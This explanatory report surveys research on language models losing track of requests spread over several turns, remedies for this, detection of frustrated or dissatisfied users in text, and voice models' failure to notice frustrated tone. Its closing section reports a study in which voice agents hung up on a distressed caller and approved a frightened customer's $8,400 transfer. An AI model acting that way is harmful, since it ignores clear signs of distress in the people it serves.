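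Part of the loss comes from wording. BM25, a standard method that matches keywords, found 45.6% of the needed passages when it searched with the original question, but 18.6% when it searched with the same information written as a list of casual clues in one message. Handa and Azad call this "lost in translation". In the terms used earlier, the model did *not perceive* the missing passages, because the search did not retrieve them.

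Other losses occur when the system finds the evidence but doesn't use it. Handa and Azad compared conversations in which the system had found every needed passage in both the full and the split condition, and the split versions still scored 11.6 points lower.

A team that runs such an assistant therefore has to check both whether the search found the right passages and whether the answer used them. Casual wording hurt search much less when a language model first picked out names or keywords. Losses also differed between models. Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, lost 0.7 points on average and Luna lost 5.4, though Luna still scored higher in the split condition.

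### Remedies that need no retraining

Several remedies change only what the product sends to the model. Two research teams measured some of them with GPT-4o-mini on the same four tasks (Python, database queries, software commands and maths), where the full instruction scores about 87:

| Remedy | Score | Gain over split | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (split condition) | 50.4 | | Laban and colleagues |
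| Repeat all earlier pieces at every turn | 61.8 | +11.4 | Laban and colleagues |
| Add a final recap of all the pieces | 66.5 | +16.1 | Laban and colleagues |
| Put all the pieces in one new message | 84.4 | +34.0 | Laban and colleagues |
| None (split condition) | 53.6 | | Liu and colleagues |
| Summarise the conversation | 54.7 | +1.1 | Liu and colleagues |
| Store and retrieve facts with a memory tool | 56.5 | +2.9 | Liu and colleagues |
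| Rewrite the conversation as one clear request | 73.9 | +20.3 | Liu and colleagues |

The gains are easier to compare than the scores, because Liu and colleagues sent the pieces in a more logical order.

In the recap test, the simulated user says that the earlier answers were wrong, lists every piece of the request again and asks for another attempt. This is done only in conversations that have already failed, and the model then solved about a third of them. A fresh conversation would do much better. GPT-4o-mini fails only 15.6% of the time when it gets all the pieces in one new message. Even if all those failures fell on problems it had got wrong when the pieces were split across messages, a fresh start would still solve more than two-thirds of those problems.

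This difference also suggests that the old answers in the transcript cause the failures that remain after the recap. By then the request is complete and the user has clearly rejected those answers, so a misunderstanding about what the user wants can hardly explain the failures.

Laban and colleagues call the recap unrealistic because a product can't predict which turn will be the last. But a complaint such as the bookkeeper's "still 0" would be a natural time for one. Repeating every piece at each turn avoids the timing problem but helped less. For GPT-4o, it recovered about 18% of the loss, compared with 52% for the recap.

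Handa and Azad tried both remedies with document search. Combining the user's information could restore full single-message performance for search methods that first extract names or keywords, but it recovered only part of the loss for the others.

Huang and colleagues tested several ways to shorten the history in real conversations with four models, and used a GPT-5 judge to compare the results. Replacing each of the model's old replies with a one-sentence summary worked best and often beat keeping the full transcript. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked as well as keeping everything.

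Deleting all the assistant's earlier replies but keeping the user's messages modestly lowered the quality of new replies, because users sometimes refer to the earlier ones. In one chat, a user who had asked for citations wrote that the second one was not working, which makes no sense without the list. Deleting the whole history made new replies much worse.

The researchers also trained a small program to decide at each turn whether to include the old replies. It kept over 99% of the full transcript's performance at 87% of the cost. This result mainly shows a saving, and the evidence for better answers comes from the summaries and the maths problems.

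Liu and colleagues placed a second language model between the user and the assistant. It rewrites the conversation as one complete request in the user's voice, and the assistant sees only that request. GPT-5.2's score rose from 48.5 to 72.6, and the score of DeepSeek's reasoning model rose from 60.8 to 81.9, so each recovered a little over half of what it had lost.

Another model wrote the rewriting model's guidelines from a few failed conversations, each paired with a clear version of the same request. One of Liu and colleagues' sample guidelines tells the rewriting model to take facts only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies. That would help with almost any user, although they present the method as learning how a particular user communicates. Rewriting may therefore work largely because it removes the assistant's earlier answers. The examples also came from the same simulated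 benchmark as the test, so the gain could be smaller with real people.

A user can get much the same effect by starting a new chat. Laban and colleagues suggest asking the model to consolidate everything the user has said, then pasting the result into a new conversation. The score of 84.4 for one new message shows what this can achieve if the consolidated request is complete and correct. The researchers did not measure how well a confused model writes that request. The model may add its own guesses, so the user should read the request before pasting it.

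Users rarely start over within a chat, so a product could offer to restart it, with their messages combined into one request that they can correct.

Simpler adjustments did little. Warning the model that details would arrive over several turns improved results by about 1%, according to the conference version of the paper (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). Setting the *temperature*, which controls how random a model's choices are, to its lowest value cut GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 in the full condition but left it around 30 in the split one. A small difference in an early reply can change the course of the rest of the conversation.

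None of these remedies prevents the model from guessing. To avoid guessing, it would have to ask for the missing detail or be rewarded in training for waiting.

### Are the simulated users too artificial?

The simulated user states the goal in the first message, then adds one fact at a time until it has supplied them all. It never gives up or changes its mind, and it rarely says that an answer is wrong. Laban and colleagues accept that these conversations don't represent real ones. They use the simulator to study models, and they make no claims about how people behave.

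They also think real conversations would be harder, so the test underestimates the problem. The Decoder reports that Laban still suspects this after the retest, and adds that users who change their minds would probably cause larger losses. That is reasonable, but real conversations could also be easier in one respect. Users in the Stanford study often corrected Claude, which simulated users seldom do, and a clear correction might stop a wrong guess from spreading.

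Users may not reveal a request in such tiny pieces, so the researchers also tested 31 instructions, each cut into anywhere from two to eight pieces. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 to 49 points with two pieces and reached 71 with eight, so more than half of the rise came from the first cut. People do spread requests out. In an experiment by Chang, Anderson and Hofman, which Laban and colleagues cite, people who had to recreate a complete question through chat gave all of its details only 34% of the time.

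Errors by the simulator don't explain the results. The researchers read through a sample of the conversations and judged about 98% of them valid.

The objection limits the 39% figure to requests whose details arrive gradually and change the whole answer. The figure is probably far too high for an average chat. Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of users' later messages in real chats made sense without the earlier conversation, and such messages give the model nothing to combine. But context pollution also appeared in real conversations, so the simulator did not cause the weakness. The original test covered only English text and tasks with gradable answers, which excludes work such as creative writing.

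A company can make the test more realistic by using its own cases. The researchers took about three hours to prepare 100 instructions by hand. A team that runs a spreadsheet assistant could split solved support requests, including the bookkeeper's, across several messages and add a condition where the simulated user replies "still 0" to every wrong formula. The results would show whether complaints help the model recover or only lengthen a transcript full of wrong answers.

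## Detecting frustration and dissatisfaction in typed messages

An assistant can offer a fresh start after a failed answer only if it detects the failure. The bookkeeper's "0 AGAIN. did you read what i wrote" is easy to detect, but her earlier "no. same." is harder because it contains no emotional word. A detector's designers must choose what it looks for, whose judgement it should match and how much of the conversation it reads. These choices can affect its measured accuracy as much as the choice of method does.

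### Emotion, dissatisfaction and failure

A detector can look for the emotion a message shows, the dissatisfaction the user feels, or failure at the task. In the bookkeeper's conversation, the failure came first and the visible frustration last.

Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to whether a chatbot succeeded. *GAUGE* (2026) had three people rate 150 transcripts of AI agents handling service tasks for simulated users. Their satisfaction ratings were almost useless for predicting whether the agent had completed the task. So were their ratings of respect, clarity, helpfulness and willingness to return, none of which had a correlation with success above 0.17.

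Those raters were bystanders, but people who judge replies for themselves show a similar gap. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that participants were most satisfied with genuine answers, less satisfied with made-up ones and least satisfied with refusals. A user may therefore be satisfied with a wrong answer or disappointed by an honest refusal.

A team that needs correct answers has to check them, for example by running a formula the chatbot gives. Dissatisfaction is still worth detecting, because it shows the user wants something to change.

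### Whose labels to trust

A team needs examples labeled with the right answer to train or test a detector. For dissatisfaction, the label can come from the user or from someone who reads the transcript later.

Readers agree more about what a message does than about how its writer feels. Researchers often measure agreement with *kappa*, which is 0 when two people agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, reached a kappa of 0.70 when two of them marked whether a message contained feedback on the previous reply. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), pairs of annotators read two dialogues and chose the one that the user would find more satisfying, or "about the same". They agreed 47.4% of the time, a kappa of 0.19.

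Feedback is easier to agree on partly because the category is broad and includes requests for more detail. Liu, Zhang and Choi found feedback in 165 of the 179 follow-up messages they labelled from WildChat. A feedback detector would flag nearly all of these messages, so it would be a poor way to spot frustrated or dissatisfied users.

Users know better than readers whether a reply disappointed them, and their ratings are hard to predict. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, compared several automatic judges with the ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies. They measured *precision*, the share of a detector's flags that are right, and *recall*, the share of dissatisfied cases that it flags. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

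F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Language models that judged the replies without information about the user identified the dissatisfying ones with an F1 of 0.17 to 0.30. A judge given a summary of the user's past ratings reached 0.37. On a subset of 20 users, a stronger model with the same kind of summary scored only slightly higher than the original (0.416 versus 0.405). Most of the participants were Chinese students planning things such as trips and meals, so the figures may differ for other users or tasks. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (2026) reports that four language-model judges predicted users' satisfaction with personalised research reports no better than always guessing the more common answer.

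Yet in *GAUGE*, two language models matched the human raters' satisfaction scores almost as closely as the raters matched one another. The tasks differ too much for a strict comparison, but together these results suggest that a model can match an outside observer's ratings and still misjudge how the user feels. A high accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who supplied the labels.

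### Keywords, classifiers and prompted models

*Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024) compares common methods of detecting frustration on 555 real conversations. The researchers work at Telepathy Labs, a Swiss company whose system books appointments and directs calls. Three of the company's experts marked each conversation as frustrated or not, agreeing with a kappa of 0.48, and then settled their disagreements.

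The company's own detector used keyword rules, which flagged a message if it contained profanity, an insult or a word for a negative emotion. Every flag was right, but about a third of the 555 conversations had frustrated users, and the rules found only 1% of those. Users mostly showed their frustration through what they repeated or rejected. In one example, the user can only come after 6 pm because of work, and the system offers the next free slot anyway.

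This table gives the results for the main methods. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for frustrated and non-frustrated conversations.

| Method | Text it read | Precision | Recall | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | User's messages | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Sentiment classifier | Last message | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Sentiment classifier | Whole conversation | 0.34 | 0.92 | 0.34 |
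| Classifier using conversation features | Whole conversation | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o, no examples | Whole conversation | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Llama-3.1-405B, two examples | Whole conversation | 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.87 |

The sentiment classifier is a fairly small neural network that labels a text as positive or negative. It performed much worse when it read the whole conversation, because it also read the system's words and could mistake repeated apologies for the user's mood. It flagged nearly every conversation, which explains the high recall and low precision.

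The next classifier detects signs of a stuck conversation rather than emotion. It uses measurements such as the similarity between one user message and the next, how much the system repeats itself and the number of turns. One measurement, the Jaccard index, divides the number of words two messages share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "10 more" and "5 more" share one word out of three, so their index is 1/3. This classifier worked better than the ready-made emotion models, but the comparison is not quite fair because the researchers fitted the classifier to the company's own kind of data.

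The researchers prompted the language models with a description of frustration that included repeated requests, rejected suggestions and long unresolved conversations. The prompt also explained that some back and forth is normal when people book an appointment. The model then read the conversation and answered 1 for frustrated or 0 for not frustrated. GPT-4o's macro-F1 fell from 0.86 to 0.67 when it saw only the last message instead of the whole conversation. Adding two examples made it more cautious but not better overall.

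These are good results for a method that needs no training, but they measure agreement with the company's staff, and nobody asked the users themselves. The data also seem to be transcripts of phone calls, since they include "uh" and "ah" and average three words or word fragments per user turn. The text leaves out tone of voice, and typed chats are usually longer and cover far more topics.

Prompted models have done less well on open-ended chats. Liu, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o-mini look for user feedback in real conversations. On short excerpts that always ended in feedback, its recall was 69%. When it had to label every follow-up message, its recall was 36% and precision 61%. A team should therefore test a detector on complete conversations, including those without feedback.

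*Understanding Common Ground Misalignment in Goal-Oriented Dialog* (Sarkar, Srikanth and colleagues, 2025) examines misunderstandings in 200 chats between people fixing problems with the Ubuntu operating system. The models tested caught explicit requests for clarification but struggled with subtler cases. In one chat, a helper's instruction began with "try", and the other person typed that word as part of the command. GPT-4o did not identify this as the cause of the trouble.

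### Dissatisfaction in real ChatGPT conversations

The best evidence on ordinary chats comes from users who labelled their own conversations. For *Understanding Users' Dissatisfaction with ChatGPT Responses* (2023), Kim, Lee and colleagues recruited 107 people online and asked them to look through their last 30 days of ChatGPT history. Participants shared conversations with at least one disappointing reply, marked each such reply, rated how dissatisfied they had been, and described what they did next.

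The published dataset covers 94 of these users, with 249 conversations and 377 disappointing replies, all from GPT-3.5. The most common complaint was that ChatGPT had not understood what the user meant (32%), while inaccurate information caused the strongest dissatisfaction. Participants earned a small bonus for each extra disappointing reply they reported, which may have encouraged them to include minor ones.

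Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fluent Responses*, used the English part of this dataset to test whether a detector can recognise dissatisfaction from the user's next message. After removing unsuitable conversations, they had 107 dialogues with 824 user messages. They labelled a message dissatisfied if it came directly after a reply that the user had marked as disappointing, whether or not the message itself sounded unhappy. This applied to 147 messages, or 17.8%.

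The researchers scored each method by the *area under the precision-recall curve*. They ranked the messages by the detector's score, from highest to lowest, then moved a cut-off down the list, flagging everything above it and recording precision and recall at each step. The area under the resulting curve is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall.

Suppose two of ten messages express dissatisfaction, and the detector ranks them first and fourth. Flagging only the top message gives a precision of 100%, and flagging the top four gives 50%, because two of the four are right. Each dissatisfied message adds half of the total recall, so the area under the precision-recall curve is 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 50% = 75%.

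A detector that guesses puts the messages in random order. About 17.8% of the messages it flags will be dissatisfied wherever the cut-off falls, because 17.8% of all the messages are dissatisfied. The precision-recall curve is therefore a flat line at 17.8%, and the area under it is also 17.8%. A perfect detector would score 100%.

Here are the scores of some of the methods, in per cent:

| Method | Assistant's reply only | User's message only | Reply and user's message | User's previous and current messages |
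|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small, a small trained classifier | 32.0 | 33.1 | 33.0 | 33.2 |
| GPT-5.1, no examples | 20.3 | 25.9 | 19.9 | 23.7 |
| GPT-5.1, two examples | 18.9 | 26.1 | 20.7 | 26.0 |
| Local Outlier Factor, an anomaly detector | 26.2 | 20.0 | 27.5 | 32.8 |

The best scores are about 33%, nearly twice the score of guessing but far from reliable. GPT-5.1 never scored above 26.1%, although it is much more capable than the small classifier. It had to answer only yes or no, while the measure rewards a fine ranking, so graded answers might have scored higher. Newer models may also do better, but a stronger model won't help when the message contains no sign of dissatisfaction.

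The small classifier may have had an unfair advantage because the researchers split the data by message, so messages from one conversation could appear in both the training and test sets. It could then have learned to recognise the topic of a conversation that went badly. The classifier did almost as well with only the assistant's reply as with the user's message, which fits this explanation. The researchers note that each example contains at most one earlier message, which limits the overlap, and that they would prefer to split by conversation if they had more data.

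Anomaly detection treats dissatisfied messages as unusual ones. The method in the table first turns each text into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar texts close together. It then compares how crowded the space is around a message with how crowded it is around its neighbours:

outlier score = average density around the neighbours / density around the message

An ordinary message scores about 1, and one that differs from the others scores higher. With only the current message, this method did little better than guessing (20.0%). Adding the user's previous message raised its performance to 32.8%, the largest gain in the English results.

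One user asked for an Instagram bio for a shop that sells Apple Watches and answered the reply with "SHORTER". A detector can infer very little from that word alone, but next to the original request it looks like a complaint about the reply's length. The capitals don't help detect frustration, because the user typed the first request in capitals too.

Saito and colleagues examined 30 dissatisfied messages that became easier to detect in this way. These messages averaged 10.4 words, compared with 27.6 for 24 messages that stood out under every condition that included the user's message. The 30 messages also differed more in style from the user's previous message. A change in how someone writes therefore seems to be a more useful cue than their general writing style.

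These results come from a very small dataset. Each test set contained roughly 250 messages, of which about 44 expressed dissatisfaction, and scores often moved by several points between one random split and the next. The differences between the best methods are too small to show which is best. The safer conclusion is that typed messages contain some signs of dissatisfaction and that current methods detect them poorly.

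### How many flags are right

Suppose a detector reads 1,000 messages, 178 of them dissatisfied, as in Saito's data. It catches 70% of those 178 and wrongly flags 20% of the rest.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dissatisfied | 125 | 53 | 178 |
| Not dissatisfied | 164 | 658 | 822 |
| Total | 289 | 711 | 1,000 |

Only 125 of the 289 flags are right, or 43%. The detector is wrong more often than right when it raises a flag, because satisfied messages are so much more common that even a modest error rate among them produces many false alarms. In general, if p is the share of dissatisfied messages, r the recall and f the share of other messages wrongly flagged, then:

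precision = p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This detector is slightly better than those in the study. Its area under the curve would be about 36%, from 0.7 × 43% for the messages it catches plus 0.3 × 17.8% for the rest, where it does no better than chance.

The detector would probably do worse in an ordinary product. Kim's participants chose conversations in which something had gone wrong, so dissatisfied messages are likely to be rarer in everyday use. If only 5% of messages were dissatisfied, about 16% of the detector's flags would be correct. For four out of five flags to be correct at the original rate of 17.8%, it would have to wrongly flag fewer than 4% of the messages that weren't dissatisfied.

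A flag should therefore trigger only actions that do little harm if the flag is wrong. The assistant can check its last answer against everything the user has said, or briefly ask whether the answer worked. It needs stronger evidence before telling users that they seem frustrated or moving them to a human agent, since more than half of flagged users would be puzzled.

Two flags in a row are better evidence than one. If the user's state stayed the same across both messages and the detector's errors were independent, the second flag would raise the chance of real dissatisfaction from 43% to about 73%. In practice the increase will be smaller, because someone who always writes tersely can trigger a false flag every time.

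Flags are more reliable in bulk. In the example, the detector flags 28.9% of messages although only 17.8% are dissatisfied, but a team that knows its error rates can correct for this:

(28.9% − 20%) / (70% − 20%) = 17.8%

The team can then compare one version of its product with the next, as long as the error rates stay the same. If a lab trains on individual flags, though, it will also train on the false alarms.

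Even keyword rules can be useful for tracking a trend. Part of the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, leaked on 31 March 2026. According to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic's Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, the code appears to scan what users type for signs of frustration. A developer quoted in Futurism's *Rage Counter* reports that it looks for phrases such as "wtf" and "this sucks", and that a match adds a note to the company's usage data without changing how the assistant behaves. Such a count misses nearly all dissatisfied users, but a sudden rise after an update could still indicate a problem.

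### Typical errors

Short messages cause false alarms because many satisfied users write them. Most of the Claude conversations in the Stanford study were blunt, so bluntness alone is a poor sign of frustration. Comparing a message with the same user's earlier ones helps, and past ratings also helped in Wang's study.

Some users do not change their style when they are dissatisfied. In Saito's data, one user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then for "5 more". The user had marked the reply before the second request as disappointing, yet most readers would probably take that request as a sign of interest. The anomaly detector missed the dissatisfaction because the two messages are so alike, but a classifier detected it.

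Sarcasm reverses the literal meaning of a message. If the bookkeeper had written "great, another formula", a sentiment classifier could easily have counted it as praise. A model that processes the whole conversation is more likely to detect the sarcasm, because the earlier messages show that the previous formulas failed.

A model can mistake a change of topic for dissatisfaction. One user received an explanation of how to write a search function and replied with only a line of code. GPT-5.1 wrongly labelled the message as dissatisfied when it also read the previous reply, probably because the message did not seem to follow from that reply. Negotiation causes a similar error. Every method that Hernandez Caralt's team tried had trouble with long bookings in which the user calmly turned down one proposed time after another.

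Detection may also vary by language and culture. When Saito and colleagues tested their anomaly detector on small sets of Polish, Spanish and Japanese conversations, adding the previous message no longer gave a clear gain. In one Japanese example, the user corrected the assistant about which television programme they meant but was not dissatisfied with the reply. The researchers suggest that Japanese users may show dissatisfaction less openly. With only 6 to 50 dissatisfied messages per language, though, the differences could also come from chance or from how well the software handles each language.

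In the student chats analysed in *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), messages such as "thats still wrong" were among the strongest signs that a student would stop using ChatGPT. But methods that read messages cannot detect dissatisfied users who leave without responding to a bad reply. Saito and colleagues had to drop 50 of 157 English conversations, nearly a third, because the user wrote nothing after a disappointing reply. A product could instead look at when people leave, but Hernandez Caralt and colleagues warn that people also hang up for reasons unrelated to frustration, and that some frustrated users carry on.

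## Hearing frustration in the user's voice

A detector that reads only a transcript, like those Hernandez Caralt's team compared, can't use the caller's tone of voice. If the bookkeeper had spoken to her assistant, she might have said "still zero, please fix" in a weary voice, and only her tone would have shown that she was losing patience.

### Two designs and what each discards

A transcript-based assistant, also called a cascade or chained pipeline, links a speech recogniser, a language model and a speech synthesiser that reads the reply aloud. In most voice-native models, a neural network called an audio encoder converts the recording into lists of numbers, which the language model processes along with any text.

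OpenAI's developer guide *Voice agents* describes both designs. The chained pipeline suits developers who want to control every stage, while the Realtime API uses a single model that, according to OpenAI, works directly with audio. The guide also describes GPT-Live, a full-duplex product with a separate backend. If that backend receives only text, it will base its decisions on the user's words alone, even if the conversation sounds natural.

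*Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (Mangla, 2026) measured what Whisper, a widely used speech-to-text model, loses in transcription. In 150 calls where the important cue lay in the delivery, the hesitations or the speaker, Whisper transcribed none of the added fillers or repetitions and dropped 35 of 36 second voices and 11 of 13 background sounds. A transcriber that adds tags for emotions and sounds improved the pipeline's decisions by only 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. Buyers should be wary of "sentiment" scores from speech-recognition companies, because the companies Mangla checked calculate them from the transcript.

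Voice-native models also discard information, but less visibly. Many audio encoders learned by transcribing speech, where tone hardly matters. Pang, Chaubey and Soleymani (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs Listen or Read?*, found that some acoustic detail weakens in the encoder's deeper layers and again where the encoder's output enters the language model. A voice-native model therefore receives the sound of the user's voice, but that sound may not affect its reply.

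### The same task recorded four ways

*Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It* (Luo, Lu and Salam, 2026) is the most direct test of frustration in the voice. Luo, Lu and Salam, at New York University Abu Dhabi, started with 400 tasks from four benchmarks that cover general knowledge, science, maths and instruction following. A language model turned each task into a spoken script, then rewrote the script to sound impatient without changing the task. One rewritten maths problem opens by asking the assistant to "just actually read this carefully".

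An automatic check removed 47 tasks because the rewrite had lost something, such as the answer options. Three reviewers checked the remaining 353 and corrected five. A speech synthesiser then read both scripts for each task in a calm and a frustrated tone, using the same synthetic speaker throughout. This produced 1,412 clips, four per task, so the researchers could vary the wording and the tone separately.

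They first checked that the frustrated voice expressed frustration. One emotion-recognition program rated it higher in arousal (energy or agitation) in 76% of the pairs that differed only in voice, but another labelled 82% of the frustrated-voice clips neutral. Ten people then judged 15-second excerpts from 50 of the tasks, all with calm wording, and were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They called 56% of the frustrated-voice excerpts frustrated, but also 25% of the calm-voice ones.

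People can hear this frustration, but not reliably. If 18% of spoken messages came from frustrated users, a detector as accurate as these listeners would be correct for only about a third of the messages it flagged.

Next, the researchers asked eight voice-native models to ignore the words and label each speaker's tone as neutral or frustrated. In separate runs, the models simply did the tasks. This table shows the main results:

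| Model | Calm words, frustrated voice: labelled frustrated | Frustrated words, calm voice: labelled frustrated | Acted anger: labelled frustrated | Change in accuracy with frustrated voice (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.8% | 70.0% | 91.7% | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 74.8% | 75.0% | +3.0 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1.6% | 60.2% | 95.8% | −0.9 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 1.7% | 64.3% | 94.8% | +7.7 |
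| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite | 0.5% | 65.7% | 100.0% | −2.6 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 0.0% | 69.3% | 20.8% | +1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 0.0% | 39.9% | 72.6% | −0.6 |
| MiMo-Audio-7B | 3.1% | 66.9% | 96.9% | −2.0 |

When the words were calm, no model labelled the frustrated voice as frustrated in more than 3.1% of clips. On the excerpts that people had judged, the models were right 48 to 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The acted-anger column comes from recordings of actors speaking neutral sentences in a strongly angry voice. Seven of the eight models detected this anger in 73 to 100% of clips, and none raised a false alarm on the neutral recordings. So most of the models can detect strong anger in a voice but miss this milder frustration.

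The models responded much more strongly to wording. They labelled 40 to 75% of the clips with frustrated words as frustrated, although the voice was calm and the instructions said to ignore the words. Strictly speaking, these labels were mistakes, and people made them less often. On the same excerpts, frustrated wording raised the share of "frustrated" labels by 13 percentage points for people and by 42 to 60 points for the models.

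### Why unchanged accuracy can mislead

Frustration in the voice had no detectable effect on accuracy in seven of the eight models. This does not show that the models handle frustrated users well, because a model that did not detect the frustration could have the same accuracy.

Luo and colleagues therefore combine the two measurements into four regimes:

| | Behaviour stays the same | Behaviour changes |
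|---|---|---|
| Model perceives the frustration | Genuine robustness | Affect-driven drift |
| Model does not perceive it | Unperceived invariance | Unperceived sensitivity |

"Affect" here means emotion. To decide whether a model perceives a frustrated voice, the researchers calculate how much more often it answers "frustrated" when the voice changes, and average the result over the two wordings. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share rose from 0.5% to 0.8% with calm words and from 70.0% to 72.5% with frustrated words:

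sensitivity to voice = ½ × [(0.8 − 0.5) + (72.5 − 70.0)] = 1.4 points

The same calculation for wording gives about 71 points. A model counts as perceiving the frustration if its sensitivity exceeds 10 points, as it did for nine of the ten human listeners. Its behaviour counts as changed if its accuracy shifts by more than 5 points and the shift is statistically significant.

By these rules, all eight models are genuinely robust to frustrated wording. With the frustrated voice, seven show unperceived invariance, so their results don't show how they would behave if they noticed the frustration. MiMo-V2.6-Flash shows unperceived sensitivity because it answered more accurately when the voice was frustrated, although it almost never labelled the voice that way. Nobody has explained this gain, which disappeared when the words were frustrated too.

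The distinction matters most for future models. If a new version starts to detect weariness in users' voices, it could become less accurate for weary users, and accuracy tests of earlier versions would not have revealed this risk.

"Genuine robustness" is also less of a compliment than it sounds. Luo and colleagues counted words and phrases such as "sorry" and "I understand" in replies to the instruction-following tasks. No model used them detectably more often when the wording was frustrated, and reply length did not change. That is reasonable for a benchmark question, but the bookkeeper's assistant was just as unresponsive to frustration when it sent its fifth cheerful reply.

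### Inside two open models

A model can carry information that does not show in its answers. As a recording passes through a neural network, each layer turns it into new lists of numbers. Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, on these numbers to tell frustrated voices from calm ones. If the probe works on recordings outside its training data, the numbers contain information about the voice, whether or not the model uses it.

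Luo and colleagues could do this only for the two models with public weights, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B and MiMo-Audio-7B. The probe gave each clip a score, and *paired accuracy* is the share of tasks in which the frustrated clip scored higher than its calm counterpart. Guessing gives 0.5. The frustrated clip was shorter in 234 of the 353 pairs, so a probe could have reached 0.66 by always picking the shorter clip. To correct for this, the researchers calculated accuracy separately for pairs where the frustrated clip was shorter and pairs where it was longer, then averaged the two.

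Paired accuracy in the middle of the audio encoder was 0.67 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.69 for MiMo-Audio. By the last layer, at the point where the model produces its answer, it had fallen to 0.61 for Qwen2.5-Omni and 0.54 for MiMo-Audio, and MiMo-Audio's accuracy was indistinguishable from guessing.

The two models seem to lose the cue at different points. MiMo-Audio compresses the sound into a small set of codes before the language model reads it, and paired accuracy had already dropped to 0.55 at that stage, so the cue is mostly *not kept*, as defined earlier. Qwen2.5-Omni still had some of the cue when it answered but almost never reported a frustrated voice, so at least part of its failure is *not used*.

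The claim in the paper's title that models "hear" frustration is somewhat overstated. The probes did about as well as a classifier that used 18 simple measurements, such as pitch, loudness and speed, and they needed labelled examples to learn the difference. A safer interpretation is that the encoders preserve faint acoustic traces of frustration, which a model might be trained to use.

There is some evidence that a frustrated voice helps models detect frustration when the words are also frustrated. Such a voice raised the share of clips that MiMo-V2.6-Pro labelled frustrated from 60.2% to 66.1% when the wording was frustrated, but changed it by less than one point when the words were calm. An angry voice might therefore make "zero again, did you read what I wrote" slightly more likely to be recognised as frustrated, while a weary "please fix" would probably pass as neutral.

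The study covers one mild level of frustration, in English, from one commercial speech synthesiser. The researchers had asked the synthesiser for a "strongly frustrated" voice, so real users who are that annoyed may sound more obviously frustrated. One language model wrote all the frustrated wording, and none of the eight models in the study is from OpenAI.

Every test also used a single message, whereas an assistant in a real conversation can compare a message with earlier ones. Saito's team found that this comparison helped in typed chats. But when Gemini 3.8 Flash and MiMo-V2.6-Pro were given the calm and frustrated versions together and had to choose the more frustrated one, they were right 50% and 53% of the time. Gemini chose the second clip in 94% of trials. Having an earlier message for comparison may therefore not be enough on its own.

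### When words and tone disagree

Other researchers have found the same preference for words when testing different emotions and models. *VoxParadox*, a benchmark by Pang and colleagues, contains 2,000 clips in which the words falsely describe the voice. An elderly speaker may claim to be a child, or a sad one to be happy. Across 12 models, answers matched the voice 15% of the time and the false statement 64% of the time.

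To test whether the words caused this, the researchers played the clips backwards, which makes the words unintelligible but keeps features such as pitch and volume. The accuracy of Audio Flamingo 3, an open model, rose from 17% to 39%, so the model could use the sound to some extent when the words didn't interfere. People rarely describe their own voices falsely, though, so these stress-test figures don't show how often the model would err in ordinary conversation.

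*Text Dominance in Paralinguistic Conflict* (2026) found a more gradual pattern in six audio models. They identified the speaker's emotion in 78 to 100% of clips when the words matched it, but in only 29 to 52% when the words pointed to another emotion. When the words were neutral, the closest case to Luo's, the results ranged from 17 to 76%. *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?* (2025) found that models tend to answer "neutral" when the words are neutral, and also when a clip contains no words. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) reports that dedicated emotion recognisers also lose accuracy when tone and words conflict.

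Models can also be biased toward hearing distress rather than "neutral". In *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026), models did no better than chance when only the voice expressed pain, although they did very well when the speaker put the pain into words. Most almost always answered "no pain", but OpenAI's gpt-realtime reported pain in 85% of the pain-free clips. A model that reports distress in every voice is no more useful than one that never does, so a test needs calm recordings as well as emotional ones.

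The gap between models is large. Peng, Nuchged and Yao (2026), in *Beyond the Transcript*, measured how much a model benefits from the sound itself:

recording gain = accuracy with the original recording − accuracy with a synthetic voice reading the same words

The gain averaged 9.8 points for 19 open models and 27.7 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro on questions about the recording as a whole, such as who is speaking, where, and in what mood. Yet Gemini 3.1 Pro labelled only 1.1% of Luo's frustrated-voice clips as frustrated. A good general score on audio questions is therefore weak evidence that a model will notice mild irritation.

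### Recognising an emotion without acting on it

Voice systems can also fail to act on strong emotion. In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba as agents on simulated calls. In one scenario, the system is an emergency dispatcher calling back a person who cries while insisting that nothing is wrong. All four systems ended the call in all five runs. In another, a customer authorises a transfer of $8,400 in a frightened voice, and the systems approved it in 19 of 20 runs.

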